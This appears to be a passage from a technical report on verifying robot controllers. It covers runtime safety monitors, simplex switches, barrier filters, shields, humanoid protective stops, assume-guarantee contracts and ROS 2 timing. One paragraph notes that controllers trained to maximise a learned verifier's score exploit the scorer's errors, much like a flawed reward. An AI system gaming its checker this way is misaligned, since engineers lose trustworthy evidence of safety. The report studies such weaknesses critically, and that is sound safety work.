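Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with a transparent cup. When the cup is empty, the robot can grasp it by the rim, the handle or the side. Filling it with water doubles the assumed mass, and only the side grasp still satisfies the conditions. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly, it put the gripper into the water. The researchers call this example an illustration because an operator set some of the grasps and movements by hand, and the checker didn't verify those.

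In a larger test, a real robot arm had to put a ball into a bowl and then the bowl onto a plate. LEAP succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, choosing each movement directly, succeeded in 5 of 15. The team also recorded 30 attempts by human operators, half of them successful, and had both systems predict the outcomes. LEAP was right about all 30 and GPT-6 Astra about 2. Guessing would get about 15 right, so GPT-6 Astra's score probably reflects a consistent error, such as misunderstanding the question, more than an inability to judge movements.

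LEAP's certificate doesn't establish that the true scene lies within the stated ranges, that the arm follows its commands accurately, that the conditions hold between the points the program checks, or that real contact obeys the chosen laws. These gaps matter in practice. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, the robot carried out only plans that Lean had certified, and it completed 73.8% of the tasks. In some of the failures, it found no plan to certify, so the figure doesn't show how often certified plans fail.

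The certificate also doesn't show that the conditions are the right ones. LEAP's software adds no conditions of its own, so if the language model leaves out a glass next to the mug, a plan that knocks over the glass can pass every check. A person could review the conditions, which are much shorter and more readable than a network's parameters, but would have to do so for each new task.

In another design, people write the rules. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) expresses an operator's rules, such as "always keep 2 metres from trees", as formulas in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. A formula shows whether a rule is met and by what margin. For example, a drone that passes 2.3 metres from a tree has a margin of 0.3 metres. A vision-language model only labels the image as tree, grass or water, and a conventional planner chooses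 the path. The architecture is so far theoretical. Sakano and colleagues assume that someone has translated the rules correctly. If the model labels a tree as grass, the drone may fly into it without the program detecting a violation.

### When the "verifier" is another neural network

Many papers on robot learning use "verifier" for something quite different, a program that scores how good an action looks. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 such programs and procedures and sorted them by where the judgement comes from:

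| Source of the judgement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An operator watches and takes over when necessary | Expensive and slow |
| Rules or formal proof | A program checks whether the arm's possible positions overlap an obstacle | Valid only if the rule, the measurements and the model of motion fit the task |
| A separate trained network | A network scores videos of attempts | Depends on its training data |
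| The controller's own signals | The system raises an alarm when the policy's predictions become inconsistent | A failure that looks familiar can get a high score |

FEARL and LEAP belong in the second row, the only one that can include verification as this report defines it. Even there, a rule may cover much less than the task. Wan and colleagues found that judgements generally become less trustworthy as they become easier and quicker to get.

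Wang and colleagues' method belongs in the third row. It generates several action chunks, scores each one for how well it continues the recent movement, and carries out the best. This raised success rates by 6 to 18 percentage points, a worthwhile gain for a small addition. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to several rewordings of the instruction. Choosing the best-scoring candidate doesn't guarantee a safe action, because all the candidates may be bad.

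*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that can reject actions before the robot carries them out, which the paper calls runtime verification. The network classified 95.4% of test actions correctly and let through 2% of the invalid ones. If a VLA proposed 50 invalid actions and the network's errors were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 64%. The "valid" and "invalid" labels came partly from another trained network's estimates, so the 95.4% partly measures agreement with those estimates. In simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%.

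Average accuracy is a reasonable measure when engineers use a learned score to rank finished controllers. It is much less adequate when they train a controller to maximise the score, because training then pushes the controller towards inputs that the scorer gets wrong, as happens with a flawed reward. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily robot controllers can exploit such errors in learned verifiers. Engineers who read that a robot has a verifier therefore need to know what it checks and what evidence shows that the verifier is right.

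### The dispute over end-to-end models

Supporters of end-to-end models object that dividing a controller into parts makes it less capable. In FEARL, the VLA must compress all its information about the scene and the task into 16 numbers, and adding the shield lowered its success rate further. Liang and colleagues favour simple models that learn from large amounts of data. CogACT2 outperformed many more elaborate designs, including some larger ones, and scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera angle. LEAP, by contrast, can express a task only if its library contains the necessary physical laws. Robots with learned controllers can already fold cloth, whose motion is very hard to describe in a few equations.

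Their other objection is that a proof about a poor model of the world may protect people less than broad competence does. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 obstacles, and its laser scanner can't detect 100 of them because they are made of glass or overhang the floor. Even a perfectly verified stopping rule would allow 100 collisions, whereas an unverified model that recognises obstacles from camera images and avoids 99% of obstacles of every kind would allow only 10.

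The objection about capability weakened in 2026. In FEARL's other three tasks, the shield reduced performance by at most 2.4 percentage points. On 200 altered LIBERO tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 48% of the time when it chose the arm's movements directly and 95% when it worked through LEAP with one chance to replan. LEAP scored 73.8% on RoboDojo, compared with 35.0% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard, and 90.1% on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 57.4%. These comparisons cover whole systems, and LEAP relies on a much more capable language model than a typical VLA contains. They show that a robot can use foundation models to interpret the scene and the task without letting them send unchecked commands to the motors.

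The safety objection is stronger, but it assumes a level of competence that would have to be demonstrated. Standard LIBERO scores didn't reveal that models would grasp at missing bottles. Wan and colleagues also report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Larger models alone may not solve this. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that valid actions form thin, separate regions among all possible actions, and that small errors build up over a long task. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time. The argument is theoretical and doesn't yet cover perception or memory, but it suggests that developers need to build structure into the robot as well as add data.

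Engineers can also combine the proven stopping rule with the more capable camera model. In the example, the rule would prevent the 900 collisions with obstacles that the scanner detects, and the model would prevent 99 of the other 100. One collision would remain, compared with 100 for the rule alone and 10 for the model alone. This assumes that the rule doesn't interfere with the model's avoidance, for example by stopping the robot in the path of a vehicle that the scanner can't see.

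## Safety monitors that override an unverified controller

Runtime assurance is an old engineering idea in which a safety monitor with a proven stopping rule can override a more capable controller. The proof covers only the monitor, so it stays valid when someone retrains or replaces the controller.

The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

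### The simplex architecture

The F-16 system is an example of the simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller operates the machine, and a simpler backup controller, which engineers can verify, only has to keep it safe. A switch selects which of the two is in control. On the parcel robot, the main controller could be a VLA and the backup could simply brake.

The switch has to hand control to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the robot safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can take over in that state and keep the robot in recoverable states from then on. Suppose the parcel robot must never come within 0.4 metres of a wall. It is driving straight towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop.

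| When the switch acts | Distance from the wall when braking starts | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| At the danger line | 0.40 m | 0.15 m |
| At the edge of the recoverable set | 0.65 m | 0.40 m |
| One decision cycle earlier | 0.81 m | 0.56 m |

At the danger line, the robot hasn't yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. The first monitor on NASA's learning F-15 acted too late in this way. A switch that checks only every 0.1 seconds must act before the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because the robot may accelerate until the next check. At 0.81 metres, the robot still has the 0.41 metres it needs to accelerate for one more cycle and then stop at the line.

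For a robot on a flat floor, the recoverable set is a one-line formula. For an aircraft near mountains, calculating the whole set beforehand may be infeasible, so the monitor checks one state at a time:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the machine by the next cycle.
3. From there, it simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks that the manoeuvre avoids every obstacle and ends somewhere permanently safe, such as at rest.
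4. If the manoeuvre passes, the command goes through and the monitor stores the manoeuvre. If not, the machine carries out the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

The machine therefore always has a checked fallback, provided it started with one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that with runtime checks like these, engineers don't need to verify the backup controller in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. Safety now depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If it overestimates the floor's grip, it will approve manoeuvres that fail.

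The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simplex guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the switch run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the main controller, one crash can stop all three. This is a strong reason to give the monitor its own computer.

Needless interventions are a safety problem too, because people switch off a monitor that annoys them. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a pull-up that would clear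 the ground.

### Barrier filters

A simplex switch hands over control completely, and near the edge of the recoverable set it can flip back and forth between the two controllers. A barrier filter instead changes each command as little as possible. Let d be the distance to an obstacle and m the minimum distance allowed. The filter lets the remaining gap, d − m, shrink by no more than a fixed proportion a per second. A robot driving straight at the obstacle at speed u closes the gap at the rate u, so the condition is:

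u ≤ a(d − m)

With a = 1 per second, d = 1.0 metre and m = 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second. If the main controller requests 1.0, the filter sends 0.6 to the wheels. A request for 0.5 passes unchanged. The limit falls to 0.3 metres per second at a distance of 0.7 metres and to zero at 0.4 metres, so the robot slows down smoothly and never gets closer than that.

This argument assumes that the robot's actual speed can follow the limit. At 1.0 metre, the robot must decelerate at a²(d − m), or 0.6 metres per second squared, which the brakes can provide. With a = 3, the limit would be 1.8 metres per second and the required deceleration 5.4 metres per second squared, far more than the brakes can provide. Engineers have to choose a to suit the brakes or build the braking distance into the formula.

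The filter also depends on the sensor. If a 1-metre reading may be 0.1 metres too long, the true distance could be 0.9 metres, which lowers the safe limit to 0.5 metres per second. Engineers can allow for any error with a known bound this way, but not for a wall that the sensor misses. Suppose the laser passes through a glass wall 1 metre away and reflects off a brick wall 3 metres away. The filter then calculates a limit of 2.6 metres per second, and the robot drives into the glass at the 1.0 metres per second that the main controller requested.

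When the robot approaches at an angle, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity directed at the obstacle. Correcting for several obstacles one after another could cause the same fault as in the surgical robot, so a barrier filter has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle to satisfy all the limits at once. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where no command satisfies all the limits.

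### Shields and message monitors

Some rules can't be written as a distance formula, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a coarse, finite model of the surroundings. The program treats the model as a game and removes every state from which the surroundings could force a violation. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that leads to a removed state.

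One example is a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. A small version of the problem shows how the program works out when to start braking. The model records the number of free squares ahead and the car's speed, from 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step the speed can change by at most one, and the car then moves the number of squares given by its new speed.

1. At speed 2 with no free squares, or at speed 3 with at most one, the car goes over the edge whatever it does. The program removes these three states.
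2. At speed 3 with two free squares, the car can at best slow to 2 and use up both squares, which puts it in a removed state. The program removes this state as well.
3. Every other state has at least one action that avoids the removed states, so the search ends.

At speed 3 with three free squares, the shield now blocks every action except slowing down. It works during training as well as in use, so it can stop a learning robot from trying dangerous actions at random. But the model must include everything the real surroundings can do. A coarse model also has to round distances down to be safe, so the shield blocks some harmless actions.

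Runtime verification checks events against a rule while the robot is working, and it needs less knowledge of the robot. In ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used framework through which a robot's programs exchange messages, a monitor can receive those messages too. It might check that a new laser scan arrives at least every 0.2 seconds, or that the commanded speed is zero whenever the "person near" flag is on. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues note in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) that a violation can trigger a recovery mode. By then, however, the robot may have left the recoverable set.

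| Method | What engineers must know | Computing cost | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A backup controller and its recoverable set, or a model good enough to simulate it | One comparison or one short simulation per cycle | None until it acts, then a complete takeover |
| Barrier filter | A formula for the safe set and how commands affect it | One formula for one obstacle, a small optimisation for several | Small corrections, but the robot may get stuck in front of an obstacle |
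| Shield | The rule and a finite model of the surroundings | Possibly a long search beforehand, then a quick look-up | Blocks some safe actions if the model is coarse |
| Runtime verification of messages | The messages and a rule about them | Usually small | None until the robot breaks a rule |

The choice between a switch and a filter often matters less than the quality of the model. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, both methods kept it within nearly the same region, and the filter was slightly more cautious. They also advise against adding a monitor where a simple, verifiable controller could do the whole job, since every monitor adds components that can fail.

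### A verified monitor for a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* adds a very small monitor to an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot whose task is to inspect a store of nuclear waste. The robot navigates with ordinary, unverified ROS software. The safety requirement is that it must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

The monitor is a BDI agent with a single plan. When it believes an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop request and adds "stopped" to its beliefs. A second small program, the interceptor, passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. After a stop request, the interceptor changes the speed in those commands to zero.

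The team used AJPF, the model checker for such agents, to prove this property:

□ (agent believes "too close" → ◇ agent believes "stopped")

They also rewrote the interceptor's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny automatically proved that the output is zero if there is a stop request and otherwise equals the incoming command. The robot runs a Python version, which the proof doesn't cover.

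The first proof is weaker than the requirement. The requirement uses the word "immediately", but AJPF can't express time limits, so the property uses only "eventually". The agent also believes it has stopped as soon as it has sent the request, so the property would hold even if the brakes had failed. The test environment printed in the paper generates the belief "stopped" at random but never generates "too close". If the agent never believed "too close" during the check, the property held without the plan being tested.

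The proofs also leave out the stopping distance. A robot that decelerates at 2 metres per second squared after a 0.1-second delay can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving at less than about 0.29 metres per second.

The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting place. In a simulated waste store, the monitor stopped it so often that the researchers had to retune the navigation software. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions and into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. These tests show that the connections work, but not how reliably, because the paper doesn't give the number of runs or the distances at which the robot stopped.

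The protection could also fail unnoticed if the agent's program crashes, because no stop request would arrive and the interceptor would keep passing on commands. It would be safer to require a regular "all clear" message and stop the robot when one fails to arrive. The team acknowledges other limits, including that the monitor shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, and that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose an agent because stopping next to a hazard may not be safe, and they want later versions to be able to do more, such as guide the robot back to a door.

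### Training with a filter and then removing it

Some researchers hope to train safe behaviour into the main controller so that the robot can work without a monitor. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a barrier filter corrects a network's unsafe commands while it learns in simulation. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the network learns to propose commands that don't need correcting. The researchers then remove the filter.

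They first tested this on a simulated dot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. These are the success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

After the filter was removed, a network trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training. It had probably learned to rely on the filter, since its unsafe commands never led to a collision during training. Adding the penalty largely fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which was hardly better than training with the penalty alone. The combined method had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the dot's motion,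 with a success rate of 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone.

Yang and colleagues then trained a network to control the 12 leg joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Without a filter, the real robot steered round obstacles even when its velocity command would have walked it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, whereas with a network trained without the method, the robot caught its feet on them and stumbled. These demonstrations are impressive but don't provide a collision rate.

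No formal guarantee remains once the filter is removed. The paper's theorem shows that a simplified robot, whose velocity always equals the filtered command, stays safe up to an error that shrinks with the time step. The unfiltered network may not satisfy the inequality that the filter enforces, so the evidence for the G1 is of the same kind as for any other frozen network.

Yang and colleagues justify removing the filter by the computing it needs and by noise in the robot's estimate of its own state. Computing is a weak reason when there is only one obstacle, because the filter is then a short formula, which they ran for 4,096 simulated robots at once. Noise is a better reason, but it also affects the network's inputs. By their own figures, training with the filter and keeping it afterwards works best.

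### Protective stops in factories

Factories have long used simpler monitors that work regardless of what controls the machine. A protective stop halts a machine when a sensor detects a person, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across an opening. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides such a function into detection, evaluation and reaction. It cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop whose reaction stage is two contactors, switches that cut the power to the motors. Engineers can use data on the working life of such parts to calculate how often they fail. The calculated rate is about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours for the two contactors together, and about one in 136 million hours for the whole chain from detection to reaction.

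Robots that share a space with people need a less drastic response than stopping whenever someone approaches. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person comes closer and stops before the person can reach it. The required separation is worked out in the same way as the stopping distances for moving obstacles, which requires knowing how long the robot takes to stop. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force low enough not to injure anyone. This can work for a slow arm with rounded surfaces, but not if the arm is holding a knife.

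Suppliers also offer broader safety platforms for robots, such as Nvidia's Halos for Robotics. A buyer should treat a supplier's safety claims as unproven until there are failure figures for detection, evaluation and reaction on the particular robot, because certification of a computer or camera covers only that component's part of the chain.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Most protective stops rely on the machine being safe without power. The standard EN 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on after the halt. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

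In one test work cell, a Unitree G1 carries a small cube between two stations, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain on the open side. When someone breaks the beams, a safety controller sends a stop message by radio, and the robot stops in a balanced stance. If messages stop arriving, the robot halts by itself, which is the safeguard that *Safe-ROS* lacked. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stance in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time, although 12 successes are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of falls.

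The researchers tentatively compare this stop to category 1. Category 2 seems closer, because the robot needs power for as long as it stands.

Their timings show how much the legs add:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Signal passes through the input module | 10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | 39 ms measured, 192 ms allowed |
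| Robot processes the message | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the measured radio delay. With the longest delay the system allows, the total is 1.27 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain has to be at least 2.0 metres from the hazard, which is more than the width of the cell. The robot's stopping time accounts for 1.6 metres of this. The curtain has to be even farther away if the robot is walking towards it.

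A humanoid can't always stop sooner by braking harder. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. If it stops too abruptly, it may fall.

In simplex terms, the humanoid's backup controller is its balancing software, which nobody has verified. The software is proprietary, has no established failure rate, and runs on a computer that isn't rated for safety functions. Ding and colleagues therefore make no safety claim for the complete system, even though engineers can assess the light curtain and the safety controller by standard methods.

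Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, estimate the recoverable set instead of proving what it contains. They start a simulated robot in states taken from its normal operation, trigger the fallback controller, and record whether the robot reaches a stable stance without falling or colliding. They then train a neural network on the results to estimate the probability that a stop will succeed. Because most stops succeed, they focus further simulations on the kinds of states where the network makes its largest errors. On the robot, the monitor triggers a stop before the estimated probability drops too low.

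This helps avoid switching too late, and the monitor has run on a real G1. But it is a learned monitor for an unverified backup controller, trained for one known task and environment. Even with a perfect estimate, a stop triggered right at a 95% threshold would fail one time in twenty. Until engineers can quantify how often balancing itself fails, people near a walking robot also need physical protection, such as a low walking speed and a barrier far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

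## Joining verified parts into a whole robot

The humanoid's protective stop could not be claimed safe as a whole because one part, the balancing software, was unverified. A claim about a whole robot needs evidence for every part it depends on. It also needs evidence that the parts work together, because an error that is harmless inside one part may be dangerous when it passes to another. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a perception model can be harmless on its own but hazardous once its output drives motors.

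### Matching guarantees to assumptions

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract. The contract states an assumption about the part's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs that holds whenever the assumption does. Engineers verify each part against its own contract, then check that the guarantee of each part implies the assumption of the next. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give rules for doing this with robots built on ROS. For two parts in a row, with assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the rule is:

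1. A₁ → ◇G₁ (the first part meets its contract)
2. A₂ → ◇G₂ (the second part meets its contract)
3. G₁ → A₂ (the link holds)
4. Therefore A₁ → ◇G₂

The parcel robot might have these contracts for driving among fixed obstacles:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Every obstacle reflects the laser | The map shows every obstacle within 0.1 m of its true position |
| Planner | The map shows every obstacle within 0.1 m of its true position | The route stays at least 0.5 m from every obstacle and has no bend tighter than 0.5 m in radius |
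| Motion controller | The route has no bend tighter than 0.5 m in radius | The robot's centre stays within 0.1 m of the route |

The planner meets its contract by keeping the route 0.6 metres from every obstacle on the map. The robot's centre then stays at least 0.4 metres from the real obstacles, so a robot with a radius of 0.3 metres clears them by at least 0.1 metres. Nobody had to examine the three parts together, and engineers who retrain the perception network need to recheck only the first row. But if they install a planner that allows bends of 0.3 metres, the proof for the whole robot fails, even though the controller still meets its contract. No other part can guarantee the first assumption, so someone has to check the building for glass.

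Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose the loader guarantees to release the shared arm if the door module does, and the door module guarantees to release it if the loader does. Both contracts hold if neither module ever releases the arm. Engineers can avoid this by making each guarantee depend only on what the other module did earlier. Luckcuck and colleagues instead exclude circular contracts from their rules for now.

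### How a delay breaks the link

Timing assumptions are easy to leave out of a contract. The stopping-distance rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved depends on the longest time the robot can take to respond. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, the parcel robot needed 1.38 metres to accelerate safely towards a person approaching at 1.5 metres per second. If a busy network delays the scanner's messages and the response time rises to 0.5 seconds, the robot needs 3.06 metres. The braking distance and the distance the person walks during braking still total 1 metre, but the allowance for the response time grows from 0.38 to 2.06 metres.

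No part has changed, and each would still pass its own tests. If the controller keeps using the old figure, the robot may accelerate for the whole half-second, starting when the person is 1.38 metres away. When it brakes, it is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the person is less than a centimetre away.

The controller's contract should have included the assumption that every command is based on a scan at most 0.1 seconds old. Engineers checking the links would then have noticed that no other part guaranteed this. The controller could also check the time stamp on each scan and brake if the scan is too old.

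### Different tools for different parts

Contracts also let engineers verify each part with a different tool, which they usually have to do. The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues describes researchers using KeYmaera for the motion of a ground vehicle, AJPF for the decisions of a pilotless aircraft, and SPIN for the message-passing software of a humanoid. These tools aren't interchangeable. AJPF, for example, can't handle timing and works poorly with decimal numbers such as coordinates. Fisher and colleagues add that verifying even a single requirement usually takes several techniques.

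*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) combines four tools to verify a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The real rover depends heavily on instructions from Earth, which take 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. The researchers added a BDI agent that drives the simulated rover between waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and keeps the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

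| Part | Tool | One property checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | If the agent sends the rover to waypoint A, it eventually believes the rover is there |
| The agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny | The agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating programs | Each command eventually gets a result |
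| The running simulation | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | If wind and radiation readings are both below 5, the rover classes its surroundings as "fine" |

The researchers linked the results informally, by using the formal models to decide what the monitors should check. The monitor in the last row, for instance, tests an assumption from the Dafny model against real messages. This is useful, but it doesn't turn the separate results into a proof about the rover. The proof about messages doesn't complete the proof about decisions, because the agent can believe it has arrived only if it receives a report of its arrival, and the message proof guarantees only that it receives some result, which could be a report that the rover got stuck. Cardoso and colleagues left it to later work to develop a framework for joining the results.

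### Contracts for a nuclear inspection rover

Luckcuck and colleagues, who include the whole Curiosity team, later used contracts to build such a framework. Their example is a simulated Jackal rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They reduced its software to four parts (localisation, navigation, a BDI agent and a radiation sensor) and verified each in a different way.

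For localisation, the researchers read the code and confirmed that it can report only one position at a time. For the radiation sensor, they proved by hand that it classes readings below 120 as green, readings from 120 up to 250 as orange, and anything higher as red. They tested navigation by sending the rover to random places 47 times. It stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average, within the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set, so they judged that navigation met its contract. But the worst run ended 43 centimetres away, well outside that tolerance. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres can't be right, because that run alone would push it above 3 centimetres.

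The agent's contract requires the rover to inspect its current waypoint if it hasn't already done so. The first version of this property for AJPF required only that an inspection eventually follow, so the rover could satisfy it by skipping waypoint 4 and inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers noticed this and also checked a version based on which waypoints the agent believes it has inspected. Checking that contracts match can't catch such errors, because they arise when a person translates a contract into a tool's own language.

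Checking that the contracts match each other also can't show that they express the requirements correctly. Under the written requirements, the rover must keep inspecting unless radiation is red, but the agent's contract also sends it back to the entrance at orange. A single orange reading would therefore end the mission with waypoints left to inspect, though this may be a sensible precaution.

The researchers worked through an easy link, in which the agent assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green. This is true by definition because those are the only possible values. The rules also use "eventually" instead of time limits, so checking them couldn't have revealed the half-second delay in the parcel robot. The method's most practical product is probably the monitors that a tool called VANDA generates from the contracts. Over 30 runs, they added almost nothing to the time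 the rover took.

### Languages that make an architecture checkable

The rover's contracts came after its software, but engineers can instead describe the architecture from the start in a language that tools can analyse, as LAAS did for the Dala rover. In RoboChart, one such language, engineers describe a controller as communicating state machines. Each diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so the companion tool, RoboTool, can generate both source code and a formal model from it. A model checker can then search the model for deadlock and for livelock, in which parts of the program keep exchanging signals without making progress.

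Barnett, Cavalcanti and Miyazawa (2022), in *Architectural modelling for robotics*, report that RoboChart had more than twenty proof-of-concept case studies, but none with an elaborate architecture, so they designed RoboArch, which adds layers and standard patterns for building them. They found 22 architectural patterns for robots in the literature, mostly described only informally, so two teams could claim to use the same pattern and build different things. RoboArch gives each pattern one precise definition. Its tool applies 50 rules to turn the layered design into an outline in RoboChart, and engineers then fill in the actions and state machines. The outline defines how the layers communicate, but engineers can't prove anything about what the robot does until they have added those details.

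Mauve, a language from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, also covers timing. *A modeling framework for software architecture specification and validation* (Gobillot, Lesire and Doose) applies it to a Pioneer robot with eight components, including ones for the laser, camera, mapping and navigation. Each component has typed inputs and outputs, a state machine, a priority and a deadline. The analysis calculates the longest time each component could take to finish, including interruptions by higher-priority components. The motor interface has the highest priority and needs 16 milliseconds. The control component needs only 3 milliseconds but may have to wait for the motor interface, so its worst case is 19 milliseconds.

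Navigation has the lowest priority and a deadline of 300 milliseconds. The classical calculation, which assumes that every component does its slowest step each time it runs, gave a worst case of 338 milliseconds. That would have meant redesigning the software or buying a faster computer. Mauve uses the state machines to work out which steps can follow one another, and this reduced the calculated worst case to 297 milliseconds.

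The margin is only 3 milliseconds, and some of the execution times came from measurements with basic statistics, which may have missed the slowest case. If the navigation step took 34 milliseconds instead of 30, it could miss its deadline. The team also wrote a contract requiring the robot to stop when anything comes within half a metre, but their tools couldn't yet check contracts that involve data.

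A robot can meet every deadline and still respond slowly. On the Pioneer, a laser scan passes through guidance and control before it affects the motors. If those two components and the motor interface each run every 100 milliseconds, and each just misses the output of the one before, the scan could take up to about 420 milliseconds to have an effect. Engineers need to use that total in the stopping-distance formula, rather than a single component's 100-millisecond cycle.

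### Message order and timing in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, the current version of ROS, which by default does little to control such delays. Its programs, called nodes, exchange messages through named channels called topics. When a message arrives or a timer goes off, a scheduler called an executor runs the function that handles it.

*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the default executor worked in releases from 2020 to 2024. It collected the functions that were ready, ran all of them to completion, and only then looked for more. If a stop request arrived just after the executor had collected three map-processing jobs of 100 milliseconds each, the request would wait 300 milliseconds, even if its function had a higher priority. The executor also collected each function at most once per round, so the function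 for a timer that had gone off twice might run only once.

The order of messages can vary too. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of the driving software Autoware.Auto. If a car receives "stop" and "reverse" as separate messages and processes "reverse" first, it may try to reverse at high speed, even if every component is correct.

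Teper and colleagues' remedy is to run the same ROS 2 code under Lingua Franca, a language that gives each event a logical time stamp. The program handles events in the order of their stamps and settles ties by a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same order. They tested this on a benchmark that imitates Autoware with 24 nodes. In 20 runs of a minute each, they measured the delay from the laser scanner to the vehicle's controls:

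| Delay | Default ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Average in each run, after the first 5 seconds | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest, after the first 5 seconds | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest, including start-up | 1,455 ms | 102.1 ms |

Most of the variation came from two timers that both fire every 100 milliseconds. In default ROS 2, the gap between them depends on when each node starts, so a robot could respond quickly throughout one run and slowly throughout the next. Lingua Franca fixes the gap, here at nearly its longest. This makes the average response slower, but a safety proof has to use the longest delay, which is almost the same in both systems after start-up. The benchmark's functions each did only about 0.2 milliseconds of artificial work, so real perception software would take longer.

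The conversion works only if each topic has a single sender, functions never block while waiting for a reply, and the set of nodes stays fixed while the robot runs. Many existing robots would need some redesign to meet these conditions.

Several faults described earlier, such as the deadlocks in the Remote Agent and Dala, also arose from interactions between parts. These cases don't show what share of all robot faults arise this way, because model checkers are especially good at finding such errors.

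### Verified kernels

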